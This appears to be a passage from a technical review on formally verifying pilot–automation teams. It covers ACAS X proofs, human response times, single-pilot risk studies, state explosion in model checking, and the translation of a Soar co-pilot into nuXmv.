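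*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It models the encounter as a game in which both pilots make their own choices, and proves that the pilot with ACAS X has a winning strategy. If the other aircraft can accelerate vertically at up to c, the strategy is to accelerate at the standard minimum plus c. With c = g/4, the pilot would have to accelerate at g/2, twice the standard response. The advisory specifies only a climb rate, so the pilot would have to know to accelerate this hard.

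Jeannin and colleagues' theorem covers every pilot who complies, however they do it, whereas the game theorem establishes that a safe manoeuvre always exists. Cleaveland and colleagues point out that not every choice is safe "if the pilot does not pay attention". They made the opponent much more realistic by requiring more of their own pilot. Later work can inherit such assumptions unchanged. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), for example, reuses the simplest of the earlier ACAS X proofs, in which the pilot reacts immediately.

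### How fast people respond

Engineers have used even shorter delays to certify autopilots. Sherry and Bashatah, in *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, trace the figures in US guidance. One document allows pilots 3 seconds to recognise a failure in cruise, 1 second on approach, and no time in the last part of the landing. Another has test pilots wait 1 second for detection and 3 seconds for reaction before they respond. The 3-second figure goes back to a July 1968 document, written when crews watched their autopilots constantly.

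Unlike airline pilots on ordinary flights, test pilots know which failure is coming and what to do about it. Half of the pilots studied by Pizziol and colleagues made no relevant move for at least 18 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. In the level-flight example, that delay would reduce the climb from 461 feet to 136. The comparison is rough, because a spoken order to climb is much easier to act on than an unexplained disconnection. Still, it suggests that a delay measured for one kind of alert may be badly wrong for another.

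Sherry and Bashatah propose comparing the time between the first sign of trouble and the accident with the time the operator and machine need to prevent it. Both times vary, so they would approve a design if the time needed exceeds the time available in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. Averages can't establish whether a design meets that limit. If pilots respond after 4 seconds on average but one in fifty takes 20, a design that allows 10 seconds fails the test.

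Even a perfect operator sometimes has too little time to intervene. Sherry and Bashatah examined 48 crashes of automated road vehicles, 35 of which had usable data. In 7 of the 10 rear-end crashes with data, avoiding the collision would have required braking harder than 0.7g, and they classify intervention in those 7 as impossible. In the other 3, the driver did not brake hard enough. A contract that said "the driver brakes when necessary" would be useless in the first group because no driver could satisfy it.

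Workload makes response times harder to predict, and Wang and Pinto report that the usual measures of it (performance, the person's own rating and physiological signals) often conflict. Too little work can also degrade performance, so an engineer can't assume that an idle pilot will answer fastest. Wang and Pinto also describe a short period after one stimulus in which a person can't respond to another. Bhattacharyya and colleagues' contract, however, requires a pilot to give two answers at the same step if two sensors become unreliable together.

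### One pilot at the controls

The European aviation regulator, EASA, commissioned a study of airliners with only one pilot at the controls. Manufacturers had proposed that on long flights one pilot could fly the cruise alone for up to two and a half hours while the other slept, with additional automation compensating for the second pilot's absence. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) combine literature reviews, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. They conclude that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot at the controls is as safe as flying with two.

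The evidence bears most directly on the assumption that the pilot remains capable. In the experiment on fatigue, 80 per cent of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was flying alone, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The lone pilots rated their workload as comfortable or lower and reported boredom, so a heavy workload doesn't explain what they missed.

*Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), a companion report on flights with a single pilot throughout, puts medical incapacitation at about 0.45 cases per 10 million flight hours. In the survey, crew members recognised subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, tens of thousands of times as often. The survey didn't define the term, and the answers probably include severe tiredness, so the two rates measure different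 things. Even so, a model in which the pilot is either healthy or unconscious would leave out the far more common problem, such as a drowsy pilot who may still press "agree".

A second pilot makes a large difference when the first is incapacitated. US accident data for 1980 to 1989 include 32 cases of incapacitation in charter and similar flights, with 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. In all 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot recovered the aircraft.

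The other main loss is cross-checking, which affects whether the pilot answers correctly. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Pilots can check their own work, but whatever caused a mistake may also make them miss it. Rutten and colleagues say that failures that produce wrong but plausible data, such as a false GPS position, are the hardest to detect. If the co-pilot misses such a failure, detecting it depends on the lone pilot's training, experience and alertness.

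Waking the other pilot is a slow remedy because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes, according to earlier research. The simulator experiment, which had few participants, found no effect of grogginess on crew performance. Crews handled an engine fire as well as usual, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started.

Supporters of reduced crews could fairly object that the study had no finished system to assess, since the manufacturers didn't give the researchers details of the planned monitoring and support systems. The researchers therefore concluded only that nobody has shown equal safety, which is weaker than finding that the flights would be unsafe. But the lack of a demonstration is a problem for a contract-based proof, because the proof takes the pilot's behaviour as given.

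### Four remedies

An engineer who doubts an assumption about the pilot can enforce it through the interface, monitor it in flight, weaken it, or give the co-pilot a fallback for when the assumption fails.

| Remedy | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce | Actions the pilot must not take | Cannot produce an answer |
| Monitor | Silence, sleep and collapse | Slow, and poor at detecting bad judgement |
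| Weaken | Late answers | Requires earlier alerts or a weaker guarantee |
| Fall back | Silence and incapacity | The co-pilot may be wrong, with nobody to stop it |

Enforcement is the most certain remedy where it applies, because a disabled command doesn't depend on the pilot's attention, but it can also block actions that are needed. In the European experiments, a pilot who had just woken was not supposed to take part during a fixed recovery period. Most participants had difficulty keeping to this rule, and several called it artificial, particularly when the waking pilot was the captain. An interface could enforce it by locking that pilot's controls, but then the pilot couldn't help if urgently needed.

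Monitoring has to detect incapacitation as well as a colleague in the next seat would. In a 1971 study, pilots took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, and 90 seconds on average. One proposal is for cabin crew to look in every 15 minutes. If the pilot becomes incapacitated at a random moment, the average wait for the next visit is 7.5 minutes, five times the average in the study. A button the pilot has to press at regular intervals, like the dead man's switch on a train, would have to prompt the pilot every 3 minutes to match the 90-second average. That is 50 prompts in two and a half hours, and pressing a button shows only that somebody is awake.

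Even a 90-second delay in detecting incapacitation is far too long near the ground. Cameras and eye trackers could monitor the pilot continuously, but Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that measures every form of incapacitation. They doubt that eye tracking works reliably in all lighting or through sunglasses, and they expect pilots to reject anything invasive.

Weakening the assumption is the easiest remedy to combine with a proof. If pilots turn out to need 10 seconds to respond instead of 5, engineers can enter 10 in the ACAS X theorem and check which advisories are still safe. But the system would then have to warn pilots earlier, which means more warnings about aircraft that would have passed harmlessly. Pilots may come to take the warnings less seriously and respond even more slowly.

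A fallback can remove the assumption from the proof, as the 5-second switch might. Rutten and colleagues assume that airliners with one pilot at the controls would follow collision advisories automatically. With no delay, the level aircraft in the example gains 586 feet in 25 seconds instead of 461. The pilot then has to make sense of the manoeuvre instead of flying it, and an unexpected manoeuvre can startle someone who has no colleague to help. Some small aircraft can already land themselves if the pilot can't fly.

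The companion report concludes that an airliner with a single pilot would have to be able to fly autonomously, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions in unforeseen situations. If this remedy were taken that far, the engineer would no longer need to assume that the pilot answers alerts. The engineer would instead need to verify an autonomous aircraft and have some reason to believe that a bored pilot makes good decisions at short notice.

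When the pilot doesn't answer, a fallback is usually the best choice, provided that the co-pilot's action is safer than waiting. Wrong answers are harder to handle. If the co-pilot obeys a pilot who mistakenly answers "disagree", the bad sensor stays in use. But a co-pilot that overrides the pilot will also override pilots who are right, such as one who has seen from the window that two sensors share an error. None of the four remedies can replace a second person with independent information.

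### The missing measurements

The most useful data would come from airline pilots on routine flights who aren't expecting an alert. For each alert, researchers would record when the pilot responded, what the pilot answered, and whether the answer was correct, based on what investigators later found about the sensors. A co-pilot that logs its own alerts could record the time and the answer automatically, but checking whether the answer was correct requires an independent record of the aircraft's position.

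To show with 95 per cent confidence that pilots answer too late in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases, researchers would need about 3,000 independent alerts with no late answers, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Researchers cannot surprise each of ten pilots 300 times in a simulator, so most of this evidence would have to come from many pilots or from aircraft in service.

The records would also have to group repeated alerts by pilot, so that researchers could tell whether late and missing answers share a cause. If such answers are rare and random, a contract with a realistic deadline is a reasonable basis for a proof. If they cluster in particular pilots or in the third hour of a night flight, the co-pilot needs a fallback. To find out whether an autonomous co-pilot can replace the second pilot's checks, experimenters would have to give the same faults, including plausible but wrong positions,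 to two-pilot crews and to single pilots with the co-pilot, and count the wrong decisions that went uncaught.

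## How large a team can be checked

With better data on pilots, the human model could include hesitation, tiredness and several kinds of mistake. Each addition gives the model checker more to search, and researchers disagree about how to handle this. Bolton and colleagues put the task, the display, the machine and its surroundings into one model and search all of it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid building a joint model by proving the team property from contracts. Hajnorouzi and colleagues keep a joint model but replace their simulated driver with a state machine that has 13 states.

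### How the states multiply

In EOFM, the task language used for the landing checklist, each activity is ready, executing or done. A pilot with ten activities that can overlap freely therefore has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible states. Suppose the co-pilot has four modes, each of three position sensors is good or bad, and a timer counts from 0 to 5 seconds. The team then has

59,049 × 4 × 2³ × 6 ≈ 11 million

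conceivable states. If the timer counts tenths of a second, it has 51 values instead of 6 and the total rises to 96 million. Adding a second pilot with ten activities to the original model raises it to 670 billion. This multiplication is called *state explosion*. People contribute a large share of it, as when the operator in Feng and colleagues' drone mission turned 63 states into about 60,000.

Rules about order greatly reduce the number of possible combinations. If the pilot has to do the ten activities in a fixed order, only 21 of the 59,049 combinations can occur. These are the 11 in which no activity is executing and anywhere from zero to ten are done, plus the 10 in which one activity is executing and all earlier ones are done.

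Bolton and colleagues measured this effect with a simple operator who presses keys. They varied the number of key presses and the rule for ordering them, and checked a property that holds, so that the model checker had to cover every reachable state. Their computer had a single 2.8 GHz core and 8 GB of memory.

| Rule for the actions | States, 8 actions | States, 16 actions | States, 24 actions | Time, 24 actions |
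|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the same moment | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.67 s |
| All, in a fixed order | 38 | 70 | 102 | 2.62 s |
| All, one at a time in any order | 2,564 | 1,179,652 | 436,207,620 | 5.77 s |
| All, overlapping freely | 13,126 | 86,093,446 | 564,859,072,966 | 21.48 s |
| At least one, overlapping freely | 13,634 | 86,224,514 | 564,892,627,394 | 145.52 s |

For n actions, the counts for "all, overlapping freely" equal 2 × 3ⁿ + 4, so the three states of each action account for nearly all the growth. With a fixed order, the counts equal 4n + 6. If memory use grew in proportion to the number of states, a computer with a terabyte of memory, 128 times as much as the benchmark machine, could handle only four more overlapping actions.

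The checker handled half a trillion states in 21 seconds because it never listed them individually. *Symbolic model checking* works with whole sets of states, often using a *binary decision diagram* (BDD), a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are merged. One question is enough to describe the set of all states with a bad GPS, even if there are billions of them. An irregular set may need an enormous diagram even if it contains few states. Symbolic search therefore gives a result as strong as checking every state individually, but its running time is hard to predict. The last two rows of the table differ by less than 0.01 per cent in number of states, but one took seven times as long as the other.

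Translating the task into the model checker's language adds some states that the task itself doesn't have. The original translator gave every activity and every action its own three-valued variable. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues call this "extremely statespace inefficient" in *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses* (2016). Only actions affect the machine, so many states differed only in the operator's progress through the task hierarchy. Their new translator keeps the variables for actions and computes the states of most activities from them. An activity is ready if all its actions are ready, done if all are done, and otherwise executing.

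For an activity that groups three actions, removing the activity's own variable reduces the conceivable combinations from 3⁴ = 81 to 3³ = 27. An activity with its own completion or repeat condition still needs a variable, because finishing the actions doesn't guarantee that the activity has achieved its goal. All five items on the before-landing checklist have completion conditions, so the reduction would probably be smaller for that task. The new translation also doesn't change the exponential growth caused by overlapping actions.

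### The infusion pump

*Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods* (Bolton, 2010) gives the fullest account of what these limits mean for a real device, the Baxter Ipump. The pump delivers pain medication and lets patients request extra doses. A nurse programs it with eight buttons and a small screen, and it checks each number against limits that can depend on the other numbers. The pump is far simpler than an autonomous co-pilot, but the analysis also includes a person, an interface and automation that can refuse what the person enters.

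Bolton and Ellen Bass checked two properties on a 3.0 GHz dual-core computer with 16 GB of memory. The first was a deliberately false claim that nobody could ever enter a prescription correctly and start treatment, so the counterexample would show how to do it. The second was a safety property, that patients can never request doses with no delay between them. They expected it to hold, so the checker would have to explore every reachable state.

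| Model of the pump | Operator | Finding a way to enter a prescription | Proving the safety property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full programming procedure | Any action at any time | No result | No result |
| Fewer features, four prescriptions | Any action at any time | 5.9 hours | Out of memory |
| Basic functions, 495 prescriptions | Any action at any time | 6 seconds | 129 seconds, 78,768,682,750 states |
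| Basic functions, 495 prescriptions | Follows the training materials | 57 seconds | 10.6 hours, 1,534,862,538 states |

With the full procedure, the checker took more than 24 hours to turn the model into a BDD and later ran out of memory. *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System* describes how Bolton and Bass then simplified the model. Some changes affected only how the model stored numbers. The first model stored each value twice, as a number for the automation and as separate digits for the display, and the new one kept only the number. A dose of 1.5 ml became the whole number 15, and each quantity got its true maximum instead of a common limit of 99,999. These changes made the BDD quicker to build but the model harder for a human-factors engineer to read.

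Other changes removed parts of the pump, and with them the possibility of analysing what nurses do there:

- The nurse could no longer choose between millilitres, milligrams and micrograms, so the analysis could not examine a prescription entered in the wrong unit.
- The screen no longer went blank after three seconds without a key press, and the alert for an unfinished program disappeared. An analyst studying interrupted nurses would want both.
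- The lock, the security code, the priming of the tube and the delivery of an initial dose also went, including the option of stopping that dose.
- Only four prescriptions remained, which combined two initial doses with two flow rates.

Even after all this, the checker took 5.9 hours to find a way to enter a prescription, including 5.4 hours building the BDD, and it could not complete the safety proof. Bolton therefore cut the pump down to its most basic functions. The nurse could set the size of a requested dose and the delay between doses, turn the pump on or off, and start or stop treatment. This let the model cover 99 doses and five delays, or 495 prescriptions. The safety proof now took 129 seconds, but it applied to a much simpler pump than the one in the hospital.

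### Fewer states, a longer check

Up to this point the operator could press any button at any time. Such an operator needs hardly any variables, but can drive the machine into states that no trained person would reach. Replacing this operator with an EOFM model of a trained nurse ruled out most of those states and reduced the total by 98 per cent. Yet the safety proof went from 129 seconds to 10.6 hours, about 300 times as long. (Bolton gives a factor of 284, slightly less than the published times imply.)

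Bolton leaves the causes of this trade-off to future work, but two differences between the models probably contributed. The task model added 48 variables to track the nurse's progress and tied them closely to the state of the pump, which tends to make a BDD irregular. The search also needed 437 steps to reach every state, compared with 259 for the unconstrained operator, because a nurse working through a procedure passes through many intermediate stages.

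The 10.6-hour check was also logically unnecessary. The safety property concerns only the pump, and the unconstrained operator can do anything to the pump that the trained nurse can. The 129-second proof therefore already covered the trained nurse, as well as any confused or careless one. The longer check provided a useful comparison of the two models but no new safety result.

A task model is worth using when a property fails if the operator can take any action. For example, "Treatment never starts with the wrong dose" fails because a nurse who can press any button can enter any dose the pump accepts. The response property in the two-sensor toy example also fails if the operator can take any action.

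Bolton attributes most of the difficulty to numbers with large ranges, and expects systems that depend more on procedure to be easier to check. This suggests that exchanges of alerts and answers about sensors, where each message has a few possible values, would probably be easier to check than a team whose pilot types in altitudes, headings and radio frequencies digit by digit.

### Making the check smaller

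Contracts avoid multiplying the components' state counts. Six components with 100 states each have up to 10¹² joint states, but checking each component against its own contract takes six searches of 100 states, plus a proof that the contracts imply the team property. The difficulty is finding contracts strong enough for that proof. If the proof fails, the team may be unsafe, or a contract may just leave out a fact needed for the proof, such as the rule that the co-pilot recommends only reliable sensors.

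*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) automates part of this search by extending Pacti, the tool that calculates a missing component's contract, to requirements about time. These contracts combine conditions on the start of a run, conditions that always hold, and conditions that hold again and again forever. An engineer could use the last kind to require that a pilot never leave alerts unanswered for good, by stating that "no alert is waiting" must keep recurring.

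To produce a contract for the team, the tool has to eliminate the signals between members while keeping the consequences of those signals. Exact elimination can take exponential time, and the result may no longer have the form of a contract. Narter and colleagues therefore use a method that is correct but may produce a stricter contract than necessary. For example, the contract could require a pilot to answer alerts that the team could safely have ignored. The running time depends mainly on how many signals the tool eliminates and how many "again and again" conditions there are. An exact method was faster than theirs when there were few such conditions or many signals to eliminate, and slower otherwise.

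Narter and colleagues' example, a car with automatic emergency braking, has no human model, but it shows how assumptions about a team's surroundings can be too weak. An earlier version of the system assumed that urgent traffic conditions always eventually end, and that milder warning conditions do too. Both assumptions hold even if the traffic alternates between urgent and warning conditions forever, which would keep the car from ever driving on. They were replaced with the stronger assumption that the road always eventually becomes free of both conditions at the same time.

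Mertens and colleagues illustrate probabilistic contracts with a message that has to arrive with a probability of at least 0.7. The sender guarantees a collision probability below 0.1. If the sender's guarantee holds, the channel guarantees a probability of at least 0.8 that it broadcasts the message. If the channel's guarantee holds, the receiver guarantees the required 0.7. The conclusion follows without building a joint model of the three components. An alert that travels from a co-pilot through a display to a pilot could have similar contracts, although the paper develops the theory and doesn't apply it to people.

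*Abstraction* replaces a detailed model with a coarser one. If the coarser model keeps every real run, as Rushby's autopilot model did even though it left out altitudes, a "never" property proved in it also holds in the detailed model. But leaving out the pump's unit selection removed real runs, so a proof in that model doesn't cover them.

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* automates the safe kind of abstraction. The checker searches a coarse model and, if it finds a counterexample, tests whether that counterexample is also possible in the detailed model. If it isn't, the checker adds just enough detail to exclude it and searches again. Bolton suggests this technique for later studies. The usual method of grouping numbers into ranges such as "low" and "high" didn't work for the pump, because the nurse's task consists of changing individual digits.

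A *bounded search* looks for violations within a fixed number of steps. This is often enough to find a fault. The counterexample with the silent pilot had only two steps, and Bolton used a bounded checker for some of the debugging. Finding no violation is much weaker evidence that the system is safe. In the pump model with the trained nurse, a prescription could be entered within 42 steps, but the safety proof had to cover states as far as 437 steps from the start. A search that stopped at step 100 would have found the way to enter a prescription but left the later states unchecked. Tools based on k-induction, such as AGREE, can sometimes extend a bounded result to every step.

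Sampling can handle much larger systems because it examines only randomly chosen runs. Its computing time depends on the length of the runs and the confidence the engineer wants, and hardly at all on the number of states. But showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one run in a billion is unsafe takes about 3 billion runs without a violation, or about 35 days at a thousand runs per second. Sampling also requires a probability for each of the pilot's choices, so it can't prove that a property holds whatever the pilot does. Random runs might rarely include an unlucky order of events like the one in the altitude incident, which an exhaustive search would always check.

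### Limits that faster computers don't remove

Theorists have also classified these problems by their worst-case difficulty. A *PSPACE-complete* problem can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, but every known algorithm for it can take exponential time. An *EXPTIME-complete* problem requires exponential time in the worst case, whatever the algorithm. An *undecidable* problem has no algorithm that gives the right answer in every case.

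| Model | Exact problem | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, with every state listed | Can some run reach an unsafe state? | Time proportional to the size of the list |
| Finite, described by its components | The same | PSPACE-complete |
| Timed automaton | The same | PSPACE-complete |
| General hybrid model | The same | Undecidable |
| Markov decision process | What is the highest probability of reaching a given state? | Polynomial time |
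| The same, with unknown probabilities | Do any values of the unknowns meet a required probability? | At least NP-hard, within PSPACE |
| Safety game, everything visible | Does the co-pilot have a winning strategy? | Time proportional to the size of the game |
| Safety game, human's state hidden | Does the co-pilot have a strategy that wins for certain? | EXPTIME-complete |
| Partially observable Markov decision process | Can any strategy reach a goal with more than a given probability, with no limit on steps? | Undecidable |

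The first two rows concern the same models. A search takes time proportional to the number of states, which can be exponentially larger than the description of the components. For decision processes, Mertens and colleagues note that the basic calculation takes polynomial time once the states are listed, but the number of states also grows exponentially with the number of components. If an engineer leaves the pilot's probabilities as unknowns, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution.

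Time alone doesn't make a model undecidable, because the infinitely many values of a clock fall into finitely many classes, as Rajeev Alur and David Dill showed in the 1990s. If a model compares one clock with whole numbers of seconds up to 5, there are 12 classes: the six whole values from 0 to 5, the five gaps between them, and everything above 5. Adding clocks multiplies the number of classes, much as adding activities multiplies the number of states in a task.

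A small change to how a timer works can make the reachability problem undecidable. Suppose the co-pilot may switch sensors by itself once the GPS has been bad for 5 seconds. If the timer resets to zero whenever the GPS recovers, it is an ordinary clock. If it pauses and later resumes, it is a stopwatch, and Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved that adding even one stopwatch to models with ordinary clocks can do this. Any timer that measures the pilot's total busy time also behaves like a stopwatch.

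Undecidability applies to the whole class of models, and an engineer can often avoid it in a particular case. For example, a stopwatch that counts whole seconds from 0 to 5 has six values and fits in a finite model, but the model no longer distinguishes between events within the same second. Models reach practical limits well before theoretical ones. An aircraft's position and velocity alone take six continuous variables, and *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a 2013 review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, put the limit for hybrid models at about half a dozen.

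Checking also takes more computation when the co-pilot can't see the driver's state, because its strategy then has to depend on the set of states the driver might be in. The learned driver has 13 states, which gives 2¹³ − 1 = 8,191 possible sets. Many of these may never occur, but John Reif proved in 1984 that, for games of this kind, exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. Hajnorouzi and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that the co-pilot can see everything. If the strategy depends on probabilities instead of sets, no algorithm can give an exact yes or no in every case, although one can for a fixed number of steps, such as five alerts before landing.

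### What is practical

Published examples give a better idea of what engineers can do than worst cases do.

| Model | Kind of property | Team example | Strength of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, unconstrained operator | Something never happens | Bolton: basic pump, 79 billion states | Covers everything any operator can do |
| Finite, with a task model | Something never happens, or eventually does | Bolton: basic pump, 1.5 billion states | Covers operators who follow the task |
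| Contracts | Something always holds | Bhattacharyya and colleagues: six components, nine properties | Covers any parts that keep their contracts |
| Markov decision process | Probabilities and averages | Feng and colleagues: about 60,000 states | Exact only if the probabilities are |
| Timed game | The co-pilot can stay safe | Hajnorouzi and colleagues: six state machines | Covers every behaviour the driver model allows |
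| Continuous motion, by theorem proving | Aircraft stay apart | Jeannin and colleagues: two aircraft, one responding pilot | Covers pilots who comply, for any delay the engineer enters |

The sizes in different rows aren't comparable. A checker that looks for unsafe states can treat a billion states as one set, whereas a probabilistic checker has to calculate a number for each state and gains less from grouping them. The ACAS X theorem has no meaningful state count because it covers infinitely many positions and delays.

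Theorem proving avoids state explosion in this way, but it has traditionally required a great deal of skilled work. Bolton and colleagues wrote that highly trained experts have to guide each proof, and that this guidance makes them less likely to stumble on a problem nobody anticipated. Their assessment predates AI systems that can write long machine-checked proofs. Such a system could do much of the experts' work, and the proof checker would reject a wrong step whoever or whatever wrote it. This could save the most work for a co-pilot that is updated often, since each update may require a new proof. Narter and colleagues report that US government agencies called in 2025 for combining formal methods with AI to close the gap between the software people can build and the software they can verify. That is a research goal, though, and doesn't measure how much less work it now takes to verify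 a human–machine team.

Making proofs easier would not make the human model more accurate. A proof checker can confirm that two aircraft stay apart if the pilot responds within 5 seconds, but the proof would still pass if real pilots took 18. Bolton and colleagues treat validity as a separate problem for every formal method. Larger models are not necessarily more valid either. Feng and colleagues' model has 60,000 states but uses invented probabilities. The pump model has 1.5 billion states but is based on training materials, which describe what nurses should do and may not match what they actually do.

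The pump study suggests that it makes sense for an engineer to first check a property with a pilot who may do anything, if the model fits in memory. If the property holds, the engineer needs no task model or experiments on pilots. If it fails, the counterexample shows which behaviour caused the failure, such as ignoring an alert during the landing. Researchers can then find out how often real pilots do that before anyone runs a ten-hour check of a more detailed model.

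## Whether the result carries over to the co-pilot in use

The program that runs on an aircraft may behave differently from the model that an engineer checked. The team proof for the air taxi relies on the co-pilot's contract, so it applies to the aircraft only if the program satisfies that contract. Researchers disagree about how to establish this. One group translates the finished program into a model checker's language. Others write the program in a language that also supports proofs, or check each action while the system runs. All of these approaches are harder when the co-pilot learns, or when a language model interprets what the pilot wants.

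### From a Soar rule to a transition

Bhattacharyya and colleagues wrote their co-pilot in Soar, a cognitive architecture that engineers also use to build working agents. A Soar program is a collection of if–then rules. Some rules propose *operators*, which are possible actions. The program selects one operator, applies it and starts again.

The take-off rule has three conditions. The current state must have the name "takeoff", the flight mode must be vertical, and the throttle must be below 0.9. If all three hold, the rule proposes the operator "takeoff". An automatic translator converts such rules for nuXmv, an extension of NuSMV that can also handle unbounded whole numbers and fractions:

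1. It expands Soar's shorthand, so that the throttle reading becomes a variable called state_io_throttle.
2. It works out what kind of value each variable holds. Soar programs don't declare this, so the translator has to read all the rules first.
3. It creates two phases, "start" and "run". In the start phase the model looks for an operator whose conditions hold, and in the run phase it applies the operator.
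4. It turns the rule's conditions into a condition on the operator's next value.

In simplified notation, the take-off rule becomes this transition:

(phase = run ∧ name = takeoff ∧ mode = vertical ∧ throttle < 0.9) → next(operator) = takeoff

The translator puts all the rules that set the operator into one list, and nuXmv uses the first one whose conditions hold. If no rule applies, the operator keeps its present value. Rules with a priority go at the top, but the translator can't represent degrees of priority. If two rules of equal rank apply at once, the model always uses the one listed first. The Soar program might pick the other, and a proof about the model would then not cover what the program does next.

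The translation also covers only the rules. A separate Java program calculates the differences between the sensors' positions, finds nearby airports and plans routes. If it miscalculated the distance between the GPS and Lidar positions, the rules would respond correctly to a wrong number, and nuXmv would not detect the mistake.

### Fifty queries and a model of the aircraft

The researchers ran 24 queries for the scenario with the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. The queries took between 6 and 67 steps of execution in the first scenario and between 44 and 140 in the second. Some checked that a value stays within bounds, such as a throttle of at most 1.0. Others checked that the aircraft reaches a certain state, or that one event leads to another:

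G (operator = GPS error over limit → F (sensor unreliable = yes))

The rules don't describe how an aircraft flies. When the researchers checked them alone, nuXmv returned a counterexample in which the altitude stayed at zero with the throttle fully open. A query such as F (altitude > 10,000) requires every run to climb that high, but nothing in the rules connects the throttle to the altitude. In another counterexample, the sensors went wrong but recovered before the co-pilot had diagnosed the problem. The researchers therefore added an *input template*, based on the X-Plane simulator, that relates throttle to altitude and sets the thresholds for sensor errors.

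The first counterexample is physically absurd, but the second may not be. A GPS position that drifts between tall buildings could well recover once the aircraft has passed them. A template makes the counterexamples more believable, but any behaviour it wrongly excludes goes unchecked. If it rules out recoveries like this one, the proof no longer covers a co-pilot that starts a diagnosis and then finds nothing wrong.

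### Nine errors

Bhattacharyya and colleagues list nine errors that they found through formal verification and simulation.

| Type | Error |
|---|---|
| Co-pilot design | The program had no rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree", because the interface software handled the answer. |
| Co-pilot design | The throttle rules covered values below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle went past its maximum of 1.0. |
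| Co-pilot design | The program missed the pilot's selection after an aborted landing. |
| Co-pilot design | Nothing reset the "abort landing" signal after the co-pilot had dealt with it. |
| Co-pilot design | The program recommended a switch without checking that the new sensor was reliable. |
| Translation | The translator included an internal Soar marker that the model didn't need. |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as whole numbers although the program used fractions. |
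| Co-pilot requirements | Misplaced parentheses changed the rule for choosing the recommended sensor. |
| Pilot "requirements" | The pilot selected a landing option one step too late. |

Five of the nine errors were in the program's design, which a proof from contracts doesn't cover. The last error deserves some suspicion, because the researchers classed it as an error in the pilot's requirements when the modelled pilot chose a landing site one step after the options were ready. If the fix is to have the pilot choose as soon as the options appear, the modelled pilot is now faster, and someone has to show that real pilots can read and compare the options in that time.

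The missing reliability check matters most for the team. Property 8 limits when an unreliable sensor may stay in use, and its derivation relies on the co-pilot recommending only reliable sensors. The program broke that rule. The researchers noticed this when they mapped the requirements in the architecture model to properties of the program, not through a counterexample.

The error invalidates the proof, but property 8 may still hold. A sensor counts as reliable if its reading is close to that of at least one other. If the GPS is unreliable, its reading is close to neither the Lidar's nor the inertial unit's. Those two are then either both reliable, because they agree with each other, or both unreliable. If they are reliable, recommending either one satisfies property 8. If they are unreliable, no reliable sensor is available, and property 8 makes an exception for that case. Property 8 therefore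 holds despite the missing check as long as the program always recommends one of the other two sensors.

That argument only holds for exactly three sensors. With a fourth, the co-pilot could recommend a sensor that agrees with no other sensor, while the remaining two agree with each other. Even with three, the missing check can mislead the pilot. If all three positions differ, the co-pilot may recommend the Lidar without any evidence that the Lidar is right.

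### When everything passes

One of the wrongly declared variables described the air brake, and as long as its declaration was wrong, every property that should have failed instead passed.

If a rule sets the air brake to 0.5 but the variable can hold only whole numbers, no next state satisfies the rule. The resulting proof is vacuous, like the one in the microwave oven exercise, except that here the translator introduced the contradiction. If the rule cuts off every run, the checker reports both "the aircraft always takes off" and "the aircraft never takes off" as true.

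The researchers became suspicious because properties were proved immediately. An engineer can turn that suspicion into a routine test by adding a property that should fail, such as "the co-pilot never proposes take-off". If this property passes, either the take-off rule can never apply or the model has no complete runs. One such test for each important rule would also reveal a contradiction that affects only part of the program. The engineer would have to repeat the tests after every translation, since a new rule can introduce a contradiction.

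### Two sets of properties

Even after the errors were corrected, the program's properties differed from the contract, because the team had designed the architecture model and the Soar program in parallel and gave them different interfaces. For example, the contract specifies what happens to the recommended sensor, but the program has no variable for one.

The logics also differ. AGREE's contracts often refer to the past, as in prev(reliable₁). The logic used with nuXmv can express the same things, but referring to a variable's earlier value takes extra work. An engineer can add a second variable to store that value, which makes the model larger. Timing is another obstacle, because "one step earlier" means different things in the two models. One exchange between pilot and co-pilot takes one step in the contract, but the translated program goes through a start phase and a run phase for each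 decision.

The researchers mapped each requirement to its closest equivalent. The contract's rule for changing sensors became the property that the co-pilot doesn't change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. A co-pilot that never changed sensors would satisfy this property as worded. The contract is stricter because it requires the change when the pilot agrees and specifies the next sensor, and the proof of property 8 uses both facts. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and recommend building the program from the architecture model's interface and requirements, then keeping the program and the model aligned.

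Another option is to have no separate model of the program. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a safety monitor for robots that work beside people, written in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The monitor compares distance, speed and contact force with set limits, assigns one of four levels of risk, and picks the least restrictive action allowed at that level, from carrying on to an emergency stop. The definitions that run are the same ones that appear in the proofs, so there is no translator to introduce errors, as there was in the Soar project.

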